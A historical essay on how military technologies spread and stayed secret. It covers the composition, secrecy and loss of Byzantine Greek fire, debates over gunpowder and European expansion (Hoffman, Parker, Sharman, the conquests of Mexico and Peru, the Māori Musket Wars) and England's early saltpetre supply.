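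Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, writes that scholars now widely agree that Greek fire was made from petroleum. One clue is that the Byzantines sometimes called the weapon "Median fire", and a sixth-century historian had called crude oil "Median oil". A tenth-century emperor listed places near the Black Sea and in the Caucasus where oil seeped out of the ground. The Byzantines may have thickened the oil with pine resin, since a tenth-century military manual mentions "sticky fire".

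In 1977 Maurice Byrne and John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, proposed a design for the siphon. In their design, the crew heated the oil in a sealed tank over a brazier and pressurized it with a pump. When they opened a valve, the oil shot out through a bronze-covered nozzle on a swivel, and a small flame at the mouth set it alight. Iron shields protected the crew from the heat.

Haldon helped to build a full-size version of the weapon in 2002, using materials and methods available to the Byzantines. It threw a flame of more than 1,000°C up to 15 metres, about half the length of a large Byzantine warship. Heating the oil was the main problem. Suszczenia (2023) describes in *Alternatywna broń ogniowa epoki bizantyńskiej* how hot oil leaked through the porous metal, vapour escaped close to an open flame, and the tank was at risk of exploding. The team stopped heating the oil, and the machine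 still worked.

The replica shows that Byzantine craftsmen could have built such a weapon, but they may have built it differently. Haldon conceded that the Greek word he had taken to mean a heater might refer to the flame at the nozzle, and that nobody knows whether the Byzantines refined their oil. Only two texts clearly mention a furnace, and neither is Greek. Suszczenia proposes that the Byzantines had two weapons: a pump that squirted oil, and a simpler device with bellows, a tube and a cauldron of burning material, like one that Greek soldiers used at Delium in 424 BC. This would explain why the descriptions conflict, but no Byzantine writer clearly describes the simpler device aboard a ship.

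### An angel, a curse and divided knowledge

Constantine VII, who reigned from 913 to 959, wrote a handbook on foreign affairs for his son Romanos. In one chapter, he told Romanos to refuse three things that northern peoples would ask for: imperial crowns and robes, liquid fire, and marriage into the imperial family. If they asked for the fire, Romanos was to say that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor, and ordered that only Christians make it, and only in Constantinople. He was to add that a curse on the altar of the great church threatened anyone who gave it away, and that one governor had taken a bribe and handed some over, and fire from heaven had consumed him as he was about to enter a church.

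Constantine openly introduced these stories as clever excuses, and he used the same angel to explain why foreigners couldn't have the crowns. Elsewhere in the handbook he credited the fire to Kallinikos, who lived more than three centuries after Constantine the Great. The chapter is therefore good evidence that emperors kept refusing foreigners' repeated requests, but it contains little about how the workshops guarded the secret. The tale of the governor suggests that some of the liquid had already got out.

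In a 1992 article, reprinted as *Secrecy, technology, and war* (Roland 2017), Alex Roland, the historian who reviewed the stirrup debate, gave the best-known explanation of how the secrecy worked. He treated Greek fire as a system, and an enemy needed every part of it, including the fuel, the apparatus for heating and pressurising it, the siphon, the ships and the trained crews. The Byzantines also divided the knowledge, so that people who worked with one part did not know the secrets of the others. This meant a captured sailor could not reveal the recipe, and an enemy who seized a jar of fuel still would not know how to build the pump.

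The eleventh-century chronicler George Kedrenos wrote that Kallinikos's descendants, a family called Lampros, still made the fire in the chronicler's day, but modern scholars doubt this.

Naval records suggest that part of the secret was widely known. Suszczenia cites a tenth-century list of equipment for an expedition to Crete, with three siphons for each of 20 large warships and another 104 for 48 smaller ones. Hundreds of men must have known how to work these 164 siphons, too many for the skill to have stayed within one family, but a few people in the capital could have kept the fuel recipe to themselves. The list therefore fits Roland's account better than Kedrenos's.

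### The siphons at Mesembria

In the autumn of 812 Krum, the ruler of the Bulgars, captured Mesembria, a Byzantine port on the Black Sea. Theophanes reported that the Bulgars found 36 brass siphons and a considerable quantity of the liquid there. The Bulgars now had both the device and the fuel, but no source records that they used them.

The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov has cautiously argued that the capture gave the Bulgars the secret. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree, mainly because the siphons were useless without the skill to operate them. A Bulgar smith could have examined a siphon to learn its shape and how its parts fitted together, but not how hot the oil should be or at what pressure to open the valve. Byzantine crews had presumably learned this by practice, which makes it tacit knowledge.

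To support this, Kokoszko and Leszka cite the trouble modern scholars have had rebuilding the weapon. The comparison is imperfect, because Haldon's team had no original siphon to copy and Krum had 36. But the team's worst problems were leaks and overheating, which a Bulgar crew would have had to deal with even when using an original.

There are simpler explanations too. The siphons came from warships and were probably too clumsy to use on land, and the Bulgars had no navy. The liquid was probably a limited stock that had been mixed elsewhere. When it ran out, the Bulgars might have recognised the main ingredients by smell and touch but not worked out the proportions. Krum also had little time to experiment. He failed to take Constantinople in 813 and died in April 814 while gathering siege engines for another attempt, and his successor made a long peace. Nearly all the surviving accounts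 are Byzantine, so a few failed trials could easily have gone unrecorded.

The capture shows that having a weapon and its ammunition was not enough. It also fits the idea of tacit knowledge but cannot prove it, because a ruler without ships would have had little use for naval siphons even with full instructions.

Krum took Mesembria with the help of a fugitive engineer, according to *Krum 1*, an entry in the Prosopography of the Byzantine Empire, a database of Byzantine lives. The engineer understood siege machines, but if Roland is right about how knowledge of Greek fire was divided, no single person could have given Krum that weapon.

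The Bulgars may have first used something similar at least 174 years later, when the defenders of a fortress called Moria burned a Byzantine siege work. They carried torches, resin and some kind of "fire-throwers", which Kokoszko and Leszka think could have been ordinary incendiaries. At Vidin, in 1002 or 1003, Byzantine ships threw liquid fire at the fortress, and the Bulgars put it out. They had learned to defend against it, which is much easier than learning to make it.

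### Fire in Arab armies

Arab rulers are a better test of the secret than Krum, because they had large fleets, the best chemists of the age and plenty of oil. They captured a Byzantine fireship intact in 827, and Euphemios, a Byzantine officer in Sicily, supposedly revealed the secret to them soon after. Even so, most historians think the Arabs never mastered the siphon.

Arab armies developed their own ways of using petroleum as a weapon. In the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs had special troops, the *naffatun*, who wore thick protective suits and threw small copper vessels of burning oil. A treatise written for Saladin in the twelfth century gives a recipe based on petroleum, sulphur and resins. Arab armies also hurled fire pots from catapults, which had a much longer range than a siphon. In the thirteenth century the French crusader Jean de Joinville described one of these missiles flying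 through the night like a dragon and lighting up his whole camp.

The Arabs therefore had a good substitute for Greek fire in sieges. The Byzantines kept their advantage at sea, where a siphon could probably spread fire over a nearby ship more reliably than a crew throwing pots from a moving deck. Others could develop a similar weapon independently. By 919, soldiers in China were using an oil flamethrower with a double-piston pump.

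A Latin manuscript now at Wolfenbüttel in Germany makes even the naval monopoly less certain. It contains the clearest surviving description of a siphon, with a copper vessel over a furnace at the front of a ship and a bronze tube that squirts the contents at the enemy. But the author wrote that the Saracens, meaning the Muslims, fought this way. Historians generally use the passage as evidence for the Byzantine weapon, and the author may have confused the two sides. If he did not, at least one Arab fleet had a working siphon. Kokoszko and Leszka argue that any Arabs who learned the technique would have been far less skilled with it than the Byzantines.

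### Victories close to home

Theophanes wrote that Kallinikos's fire burned the Arab ships and their crews in the 670s, when Arab fleets threatened Constantinople. He wrote more than a century later, and historians still argue about the dates and whether there was a real siege. Storms and defeats on land also hurt the Arabs. The weapon probably helped, but nobody can tell how much.

There is more evidence for the siege of 717 to 718. Ships with siphons burned part of the Arab fleet when it arrived. In the spring, Egyptian sailors deserted from two new supply fleets and told the emperor where the fleets were anchored, and he sent his fireships to destroy them. Without those supplies, the besiegers starved. They had also suffered a terrible winter, and the Bulgars, then allied with Byzantium, attacked them from behind. Greek fire helped the Byzantines cut the Arabs' supplies by sea, but the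 besiegers depended on those supplies because the city's land walls had kept them out.

The battle against the Rus in 941 best shows what the weapon could do by itself. Prince Igor of Kiev arrived with a huge fleet of light boats while the main Byzantine navy was away. Liudprand of Cremona, an Italian bishop whose stepfather was in Constantinople at the time, wrote that the emperor had only 15 old ships. Shipwrights fitted them with siphons at the bow, stern and sides, which sprayed fire in every direction. Many of the Rus jumped overboard, and those in heavy armour drowned. The historian Leo the Deacon wrote that thirty years later another Rus army was terrified of the Byzantine ships because it remembered Igor's defeat.

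Liudprand added that God had calmed the wind that day, since otherwise the Greeks would have had trouble throwing their fire. A siphon needed a fairly calm sea, a favourable wind and an enemy within about 15 metres. Arab captains learned to keep their distance and cover their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar. Even in 941, the surviving Rus kept raiding the coast of Asia Minor for months.

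Greek fire helped the Byzantines much less in holding or retaking distant territory. In the ninth century Arab forces conquered Crete and began to conquer Sicily, and in 904 an Arab fleet sacked Thessalonica, the empire's second city. The expedition to Crete with the 164 siphons also failed. The Byzantines retook the island in 961 by landing an army and besieging the main city through the winter.

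Keeping the secret in the capital, Constantinople, benefited the emperor most. The imperial fleet used Greek fire to defeat rebels from the provinces in 727 and again in the 820s, when Thomas the Slav tried to take the throne.

### The missing fire of 1204

In 1203 the soldiers of the Fourth Crusade arrived at Constantinople in Venetian ships, and in April 1204 they took the city, partly by attacking the sea walls from the ships' decks and masts. Greek fire had once helped to stop attacks like this, but no account mentions the Byzantines using it this time.

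Roland argues that the secrecy that protected the weapon also contributed to its loss. If only a few people knew each part, a death, a purge or a few years without orders could erase that knowledge, and no outsider could restore it. Charles suggests that the weapon may have declined because the Byzantines forgot how to project the fire, or because they lost access to the oil as the empire shrank.

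HistoryNet places the loss much earlier, before Anna Komnene, an emperor's daughter, wrote her history in the twelfth century. In her account of a fight on land in 1108, soldiers blew a fire made of pine resin and sulphur through reeds. This sounds like guesswork about Greek fire, but she was probably describing a different weapon. In her account of a sea battle against the Pisans in 1099, the fire comes out of tubes through gilded lions' heads, much as one would expect from a siphon.

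The state of the navy may be enough to explain the absence of Greek fire in 1203. Emperors had relied on Venice for ships for more than a century, and by then they had let their own fleet rot. The historian Niketas Choniates, who lived through the siege, accused the admiral of selling off its equipment. Even with the recipe and the oil, the Byzantines would have had few ships to carry siphons and few crews who had ever fired one. It is also hard to separate forgetting from neglect, because people lose a practical skill when they stop using it.

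That winter the defenders loaded old ships with wood and other fuel, set them alight and let the wind carry them towards the Venetian fleet. The Venetians caught them with hooks and towed them out of the way.

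## Guns, steel and horses in European expansion

Orban, a gunfounder probably from Hungary, offered to work for the Byzantine emperor Constantine XI in 1452, but Constantine could not pay him enough. He then went to the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II, who was preparing to attack Constantinople, and cast the biggest gun used in the siege of 1453. The Greek historian Doukas wrote that a quarter of what Mehmed gave Orban would have kept him in Constantinople.

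Orban made a bronze gun about eight metres long, which threw stone balls weighing roughly half a tonne. Moving it from Edirne, some 230 kilometres away, took around two months, and it could fire only about seven times a day. Mehmed also had dozens of smaller guns and perhaps 80,000 men, against 7,000 or 8,000 defenders. His guns knocked down stretches of the thousand-year-old land wall, and the smaller ones may have done as much damage as Orban's, since they fired far more often. The defenders filled the gaps at night with earth and timber, but Ottoman troops broke in on 29 May, after a siege of more than seven weeks.

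The Byzantines could guard Greek fire because few people knew how to make it. Gunfounding was already a trade practised all over Europe when Orban sold his skill in the kind of arms market that McNeill described. Other European gunmakers later worked for rulers across Asia and the Middle East. Europeans therefore never controlled gunpowder weapons, which the Chinese had invented. Yet by about 1800, on a commonly quoted estimate, Europeans held or claimed 35 per cent of the world's land. Historians have long argued about how weapons that anyone could buy might have given one small region such an advantage.

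### The military revolution

In *Guns, Sails, and Empires* (1965), the Italian economic historian Carlo Cipolla argued that Europe's advantage was at sea, because Atlantic Europeans were the first to combine heavy cannon with ocean-going sailing ships. A galley's rowers filled its sides and consumed its food and water, whereas a sailing ship could carry guns along both sides and cross an ocean with a fairly small crew. On land, Cipolla thought, Europeans remained weak against the large Asian states until the industrial age.

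Michael Roberts, a British historian of Sweden, used the term "military revolution" in a 1955 lecture in Belfast for four linked changes in European warfare between 1560 and 1660. Firearms replaced lances and pikes, armies grew (tenfold in some states), commanders needed new strategies to use these larger armies, and war had a greater effect on government and society. Geoffrey Parker, another British historian, extended the idea to navies and overseas conquest in a 1988 book.

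Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, restates his case for a military revolution with a new chronology. He dates cannon that could smash walls to the 1430s, fortresses that could withstand them to the 1520s, larger field armies to the 1540s and volley fire to the 1590s. Critics such as Jeremy Black had objected that the major changes came before or after the century in which Roberts placed the revolution. Parker now describes short bursts of rapid change within a long evolution, and argues that Europeans' ability to combine the innovations mattered more than any one of them.

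Volley fire made up for the musket's slow loading. In December 1594 Count Willem Lodewijk of Nassau described a method adapted from Roman drill in a letter to his cousin Maurice, a Dutch commander. Each rank of musketeers fired together, then marched to the back to reload while the next rank fired. About 40,000 men fought at Lützen in Saxony in November 1632, and Parker considers it the first battle that musket volleys decided. Archaeologists have examined 47 skeletons from a mass grave there and found that more of the men died from bullets than from blades, but this is a small sample of the more than 6,000 soldiers who died in the battle.

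Within Europe, a military lead could be short. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden won at Breitenfeld in September 1631 with volley fire. Fourteen months later, his Catholic enemies used the same technique against him at the Battle of Lützen, where he died.

Ottoman and Chinese armies also used volley fire. An Ottoman chronicler described the sultan's Janissary infantry firing by ranks in 1595, and a Chinese manual of the 1630s illustrates musketeers doing the same. Parker replies that only the Dutch version led to the battle of Lützen. This reasonably defends his account of warfare in Europe, but volley fire can hardly explain why Europeans did better than armies that also used it.

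In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the most widely read account of European conquest, the American scientist Jared Diamond attributed Spanish victories in the Americas to steel weapons and armour, horses, guns, diseases, ships, writing and political organisation. He traced these advantages to geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, so it had farming, cities and crowd diseases earlier. But the Chinese, Indians and Ottomans had the same crops, animals and immunity, so geography on this scale cannot explain why the conquerors came from western Europe.

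### Hoffman's tournament

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that the type of competition among European states helps explain their lead in military innovation. He compares European war to a tournament, in which contestants exert enormous effort for a prize that only one can win. Competition alone, the usual explanation, is not enough, because eighteenth-century India also had constant wars and busy arms markets, yet most of the new weapons and tactics there came from Europe.

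In his model, two rulers can fight over a prize worth $P$, which may be land, money or glory. Ruler 1 puts in $z_1$ units of military effort and ruler 2 puts in $z_2$. Each unit has a political cost, $c_1$ or $c_2$, because taxpayers may rebel or nobles may resist. A ruler who goes to war also pays a fixed cost $b$ to set up an army and a tax system. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so ruler 1's expected gain is

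$$\frac{z_1}{z_1+z_2}P-c_1z_1-b$$

He adds effort until one more unit would raise his expected winnings by no more than it costs. Ruler 2 does the same, and setting the extra gain equal to the extra cost for each of them gives

$$\frac{Pz_2}{(z_1+z_2)^2}=c_1 \qquad \frac{Pz_1}{(z_1+z_2)^2}=c_2$$

Adding the two equations leaves $P/(z_1+z_2)$ on the left and $c_1+c_2$ on the right. Total effort is therefore

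$$z_1+z_2=\frac{P}{c_1+c_2}$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $z_1/z_2=c_2/c_1$, so a ruler with half his rival's political cost raises twice the forces. If ruler 2 has the higher cost, his expected gain is $P\left(\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2-b$. When that is negative, he does not fight and there is no war.

A prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 5 give these results:

| Political costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ | Total effort if both fight | Ruler 2's expected gain | Result |
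|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 20 | War with heavy spending |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 20 | War with light spending |
| 1 and 4 | 20 | −1 | Ruler 2 stays out, so no war |

Europe, as Hoffman describes it, resembles the first row. India resembles the second, with frequent wars between rulers who found it hard to raise money. East Asia is closer to the third, because China was so much larger than its neighbours that few would challenge it.

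Weapons improve in the model because people learn from fighting. Each unit of effort gives the rulers a chance of finding an improvement, and both sides adopt the best one before the next war. If that chance is 2 per cent, the rulers in the first row, with 50 units, would find at least one improvement in 64 per cent of their wars. Those in the second row would do so in 18 per cent, and those in the third would find none. Improvements also compound, so if each one makes forces 10 per cent more effective, ten would make the same effort about 2.6 times as effective.

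Two further conditions matter. Rulers have to spend their money on a young technology, since an old one has little room left for improvement. China spent heavily on mounted archers to fight steppe nomads, but people had been refining mounted archery since about 800 BC. Rulers must also be able to copy one another, which was easy in western Europe. The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V could not stop gunsmiths in Nuremberg from selling firearms to his enemy, the king of France.

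Weapons were harder to copy over long distances, partly because so much of the skill in making them was tacit. In the eighteenth century a Swiss founder perfected a way of boring cannon from solid castings for the French. When Spain wanted the process, he had to bring a whole team of trained workers, and he obtained the right to impose heavy penalties on any who left. Europeans' improvements therefore gave them the most lasting advantage over people too far away to hire such teams.

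Hoffman has good evidence that European weapons improved quickly. In 1600 French infantrymen averaged one successful shot every five minutes, because fewer than half the men had firearms and half of their shots misfired. By 1750 they averaged two a minute. In England the price of a pistol relative to a spade fell to a sixth of its earlier level between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries. European rulers also raised far more money per person than China's did. In 1776 the central government took about 180 grams of silver per person in England, 61 in France and 7 in China.

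The evidence for the model itself is less direct, because nobody can observe a political cost. Hoffman infers it largely from taxes, but high taxes are also part of what the model is meant to explain. Revolts and opposition from elites provide some independent evidence. Daudin (2016), an economist who reviewed the book, found the historical argument convincing but thought the formal model distracted from it more than it supported it. He noted that the model gives European and Ottoman rulers the same prize, although Hoffman argues elsewhere that European monarchs especially valued glory.

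Hoffman also uses "gunpowder technology" very broadly, to include ships, fortresses, swords, lances, armour, and even training and administration. He does this because musketeers needed pikemen to protect them and everyone needed supplies. But it means that a victory by swordsmen on horseback, such as the most famous Spanish victory in Peru, counts as a success for gunpowder technology.

### Pizarro in Peru

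On 16 November 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the town square of Cajamarca, in northern Peru. Pizarro's force of 168 men, including himself, had 62 horses, about a dozen handguns and four small cannon. Atahualpa came with 5,000 to 6,000 guards and attendants, many of them poorly armed, and had a much larger army camped outside the town. The Spaniards hid in the buildings around the square, fired their guns and charged. They killed thousands of people and lost none of their own.

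Pizarro's dozen slow handguns cannot have killed many of Atahualpa's followers, though the noise added to the panic. Hoffman thinks Pizarro's greatest advantages were swords and lances used by horsemen, and his men's discipline and experience, since more than half of them had probably fought Native Americans before. Surprise was just as important. Atahualpa did not expect so few people to attack, and his followers could not escape from the enclosed square.

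The Inca Empire had a single ruler, Atahualpa, whose subjects obeyed him even when he was Pizarro's prisoner. They brought in 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold as his ransom, but Pizarro executed him in 1533. The empire was also divided. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war that followed their father's death in an epidemic. Many historians have identified the disease as smallpox, but Hoffman cites doubts that smallpox could have reached Peru so early. Pizarro had no native allies when he captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca, but Huáscar's supporters and several peoples whom the Incas had conquered soon joined the Spanish.

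The Incas rebelled in 1536, and 190 Spaniards with native allies held Cuzco for a year against an army of more than 100,000. But in the mountains, Inca troops trapped several Spanish relief columns in narrow gorges, where horses could not charge, and crushed the soldiers with boulders. An independent Inca state survived in the forests of Vilcabamba until 1572.

In southern Chile the Spaniards lost their advantage. The Mapuche learned to stop cavalry with long pikes and to ride captured horses. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553, destroyed the towns south of the Biobío river after 1598 and remained largely independent until the 1880s. They had no emperor for the Spaniards to seize. Hoffman accepts that Europeans had more trouble with less hierarchical peoples, who could adopt parts of the new technology and wage guerrilla war.

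### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses, 14 cannon and 13 handguns, according to Bernal Díaz, who served under him. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake, linked to the shore by narrow causeways. On the way there, Cortés fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. He entered the city as a guest in November and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The Aztecs rose against him and drove him out on the night of 30 June 1520. Hundreds of Spaniards died on the causeways, and the survivors lost their cannon. The Tlaxcalans could easily have killed the survivors but took them in.

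Cortés returned in 1521 with 904 Europeans. By his own count, 86 had horses, 118 had crossbows or handguns, and 700 fought on foot with swords and shields. He had 18 cannon and about half a tonne of powder. Hoffman estimates that 75,000 Native Americans fought alongside them, or 83 for every European, and other estimates are higher.

The most useful new weapons were 13 brigantines, small armed galleys that the Spaniards built some 50 miles away. Native carriers brought them over the mountains in pieces. The brigantines defeated the Aztecs' canoes, protected the men on the causeways and cut off the city's food. Even so, the siege lasted about three months, until 13 August.

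Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan late in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, so an inexperienced new ruler led the city during the siege. The disease also killed many of Cortés's allies, but he could replace their dead leaders with men loyal to him. Disease made the conquest easier but did not decide it, because enough Aztec warriors survived to fight a long siege.

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives the most weight to disease and to divisions among native peoples. He ranks Spanish weapons third, and among them he rates the steel sword above guns, which were few and slow, and horses, which were scarce. *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) goes further, describing a war in which the Tlaxcalans and other local powers pursued their own aims and often steered the Spaniards.

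Hoffman replies that the allies' choice to join the Spanish is evidence of Spanish strength. The Tlaxcalans could not take Tenochtitlan by themselves, but they could with Cortés, because his men could break open the Aztec lines and let the much larger native forces through. Hoffman sees Spanish technology and native numbers as complementary.

That argument is persuasive about the siege, where the brigantines did what no Tlaxcalan force could have done, but it does not show that technology was the main reason for the alliance. By 1521 the Aztecs had also lost two emperors and many of their subject cities, and each city that changed sides made it safer for the next to do so. Technology and allies were both necessary, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

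The Spaniards gained far more from the alliance than Tlaxcala did. Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges under Spanish rule, but the Spaniards took over the tribute and labour that had supported the Aztec elite. In the 1570s about 150,000 people of Spanish descent lived in Spanish America among 8 to 10 million Native Americans.

### Albuquerque's ports

The Portuguese in Asia had no help from disease, and many of their opponents had guns. Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed their Asian possessions from 1509 to 1515, wanted to control the spice trade by holding its chokepoints. Ships bound for the Persian Gulf passed Hormuz, those bound for the Red Sea passed Aden, and those sailing between India and China passed Malacca. Goa, on India's west coast, would be his base.

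Afonso de Albuquerque first attacked Hormuz in 1507 with half a dozen ships and around 500 men. His guns wrecked a much larger fleet and the king agreed to pay tribute, but several of his captains deserted and he had to leave. He secured the city only in 1515, when he came back with a far bigger force.

Albuquerque took advantage of a local quarrel at Goa. Timoji, a Hindu corsair, urged him to attack the city and helped him take it early in 1510 with little fighting. Within months the Muslim sultan of Bijapur sent an army that drove the Portuguese out. Albuquerque retook Goa in November with more than 1,500 Portuguese and Indian allies, while much of the sultan's army was elsewhere.

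Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of Malacca in 1511 is the best case for European military superiority. The defenders had artillery and outnumbered the Portuguese nearly twenty to one. The Portuguese landed from their ships, turned back war elephants with pikes and at once built a fortress. Such forts were extremely hard to take as long as ships could supply them. In 1568 Malacca's fort survived a siege by a force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies.

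Albuquerque attacked Aden in 1513 with about 20 ships and well over a thousand men. They tried to climb the walls before his guns had made a usable breach, and he gave up after the scaling ladders broke under too many soldiers. The Portuguese never closed the Red Sea for long. By the 1560s, Venetian merchants in Egypt were again buying about as much spice as they had before the Portuguese reached the Indian Ocean.

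The Portuguese could therefore seize a port if they surprised it or had local help, and could hold it if they controlled the water around it. This brought them income from customs duties and from selling safe-conduct passes to Asian merchants. But one open route was enough to prevent a monopoly, as it had been in the tin trade.

### Andrade, Sharman and the Asian empires

Tonio Andrade, a historian who studied under Parker, argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that Europe and China were roughly equal in land warfare between about 1550 and 1700. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese gunmakers then copied Portuguese cannon. In his view, China fell seriously behind only during a long peace from about 1760 to 1839, when its armies had little reason to improve. This agrees with Hoffman's argument that armies learn by fighting, but Hoffman thinks China was already behind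 by the late seventeenth century.

Andrade's earlier book, *Lost Colony* (2011), describes a war in which both sides used modern weapons. In April 1661 the Chinese warlord Zheng Chenggong, known to Europeans as Koxinga, landed on Taiwan with about 25,000 men. The Dutch East India Company had well over a thousand soldiers there. A Dutch captain marched about 240 musketeers against a much larger Chinese force, expecting it to run from their volleys. The Chinese held their ranks and attacked from two sides, and about half of the Dutch died.

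The Dutch then withdrew into Fort Zeelandia, which had bastions in the European style. Koxinga's first bombardment failed because guns on the bastions could hit his men from several angles. He then tried to starve the garrison out. After several months, a German sergeant deserted to him and advised him to capture a small redoubt on a hill above the fort. Chinese guns destroyed the redoubt in one day in January 1662, and the Dutch surrendered on 1 February.

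Andrade concludes that Chinese guns and drill were as good as Dutch ones, but that the Dutch had better fortresses and ships. The fort let a small garrison hold out for nine months, and a Dutch ship sailed against the monsoon to fetch help from Java. These advantages were not enough against a large, well-led army close to its own supplies. The sergeant helped Koxinga as Orban had helped Mehmed, by bringing knowledge that the enemy could not take back.

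J. C. Sharman, a political scientist, rejects the military revolution as an explanation of empire. He argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the features that defined it in Europe were missing from expeditions overseas. These were usually a few hundred men, often with private backers, rather than large armies of drilled musketeers. Parker himself dates larger field armies and volley fire to after the conquests of Albuquerque, Cortés and Pizarro, so these changes cannot explain those conquests.

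Sharman developed his alternative in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), which argues that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and deferring to strong rulers. They could dominate the sea because the great Asian empires drew their wealth from land and cared little about the sea. When Europeans did challenge a major land power, they often lost. For instance, the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, and by 1690 it had to apologise and pay a fine to be allowed to trade again.

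His account of the sea is too simple. Egypt's Mamluk sultan sent a fleet to fight the Portuguese off Diu in 1509, and the Ottomans besieged the Portuguese fort there in 1538, so these rulers cared enough to fight, though they lost. Hoffman also answers the point about small expeditions by arguing that a few hundred men could still bring ships, guns and fortification methods that Europeans had improved in wars at home. As he told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), the technology "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence".

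India is a more serious problem for Sharman, and a StrategyPage reviewer complained that he does not properly explain British success there. The British conquered a large territory in the eighteenth century, before industrial weapons, but superior arms do not explain this well either. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company's 3,000 men defeated an army of perhaps 50,000, largely because one of that army's commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed in advance not to fight. The victory gave the Company control of Bengal's taxes, which paid for a huge army of Indian soldiers. The Company's opponents also had modern weapons. The British won at Assaye in 1803, but Maratha artillery helped inflict about 1,600 casualties on their small army.

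The figure of 35 per cent of the world's land is also misleading about conquest in Asia, because most of that land was in the Americas and Siberia. Hoffman's recalculations ranged from 36 to 51 per cent, depending on how much of their claimed territory Europeans really controlled. Before 1800, Europeans had a clear lead in warships and fortresses and, in the Americas, in steel and horses. On land in Asia, their lead in guns was small or brief for most of the period.

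### The Musket Wars

Māori tribes in New Zealand fought one another with muskets in the early nineteenth century, and their wars show how a lead in weapons begins and ends. Missionaries and traders recorded much of the fighting, so historians can date it more closely than most earlier cases. The tribes had no metal weapons before Europeans came and began with similar skills, so access to muskets was one of the few large differences between them.

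Muskets were not decisive at first. Around 1807 the Ngāpuhi, a tribe from northern New Zealand, took a few into battle at Moremonui. The Ngāti Whātua ambushed them and attacked while they reloaded. Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi leader who lost two brothers there, evidently concluded that he needed many more guns.

The Ngāpuhi could get muskets more easily than other tribes because European ships called at the Bay of Islands, in their territory. In 1820 the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika visited England, met King George IV and received many presents. He traded most of these in Sydney on the way home and returned in 1821 with at least 300 muskets. That year he led some 2,000 warriors south against tribes that had hardly any. His forces captured strongholds near modern Auckland and Thames in 1821, in Waikato in 1822 and on an island in Lake Rotorua in 1823. Hundreds of people died in some of these defeats,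 and at Matakitaki in Waikato many died in the crush as they fled across a defensive ditch.

His campaigns also depended on potatoes, another European import. Potatoes produced more food than the traditional sweet potato and grew in colder places, so war parties could travel further and stay away longer. Captives taken on these expeditions grew more potatoes and prepared flax, which their captors traded for more muskets.

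Hongi could not stop other tribes from buying muskets, because ships visited many harbours and captains sold to anyone with flax or food. Te Rauparaha, the leader of Ngāti Toa, moved his people to the Kapiti coast in the 1820s partly to be near European ships, and then used muskets against tribes further south. People without guns had a strong reason to work to get them, even when gathering flax took time away from their crops.

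By the early 1830s most tribes had muskets, and the northern tribes had lost their advantage. Ngāpuhi expeditions against Tauranga in 1832 and 1833 brought ships' guns as well as muskets but achieved little. Defenders had also added trenches and firing positions to their fortified villages to protect themselves from bullets. Hongi's lead had lasted about ten years. Estimates of the deaths in these wars vary, but a common one is 20,000, from a population of perhaps 100,000 when the wars began.

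The Ngāpuhi took captives and revenge but did not keep most of the land they overran. Once all the tribes had muskets, large attacks brought too many losses and the wars died down. The tribes still depended on European traders for ammunition, because they had to import the lead for their musket balls and could not make gunpowder.

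## Saltpetre, the scarce ingredient of gunpowder

Māori tribes could buy muskets but could not make gunpowder, and most European states had a milder form of the same problem. Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre (potassium nitrate), charcoal and sulphur. Charcoal and sulphur were cheap, but saltpetre made up about three quarters of the weight, and western Europe had few natural deposits. Like the tin needed for bronze, saltpetre usually came from far away. But saltpetre could also be made, which tin could not, and almost any country could produce some if it accepted the cost.

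Saltpetre forms where dung, urine and dead plants rot, because soil bacteria turn the ammonia from this waste into nitrates. A saltpetre maker dug up earth from a stable or cellar, ran water through it to dissolve the nitrates, added wood ash to supply potassium, and boiled the liquid until crystals formed. Some Europeans also built nitre beds, heaps of earth and waste that took about a year to become rich enough in nitrates to use. Both methods needed a lot of firewood and took manure that farmers wanted for their fields.

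### England's saltpetre men

David Cressy's history *Saltpeter* (2013) describes how the English Crown tried to produce its own supply. When Elizabeth I became queen in 1558, as much as 90 per cent of England's saltpetre came from abroad, according to Reviews in History's review of the book. Her ministers feared that enemies in a religiously divided Europe would interrupt these imports. They gave "saltpetre men" commissions to dig wherever they found suitable earth, mainly in stables, dovecotes and cellars, and ignored the owners' complaints. By the end of her reign in 1603, these men supplied up to half of the kingdom's needs.

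The saltpetre men's searches made the Crown many enemies. In 1637 diggers in Wiltshire weakened the pigeon house of Christopher Wren, a clergyman and the father of the architect, so badly that a twenty-foot wall fell in. Wren's office let him complain directly to the king, but few other victims could. A saltpetre man in Oxfordshire, desperate to meet his quota, let his workers dig up churches. Some innkeepers in Somerset paved their stables to stop anyone taking the earth, and saltpetre men called it sedition when farming practices got in their way. The Crown almost always took the diggers' side.

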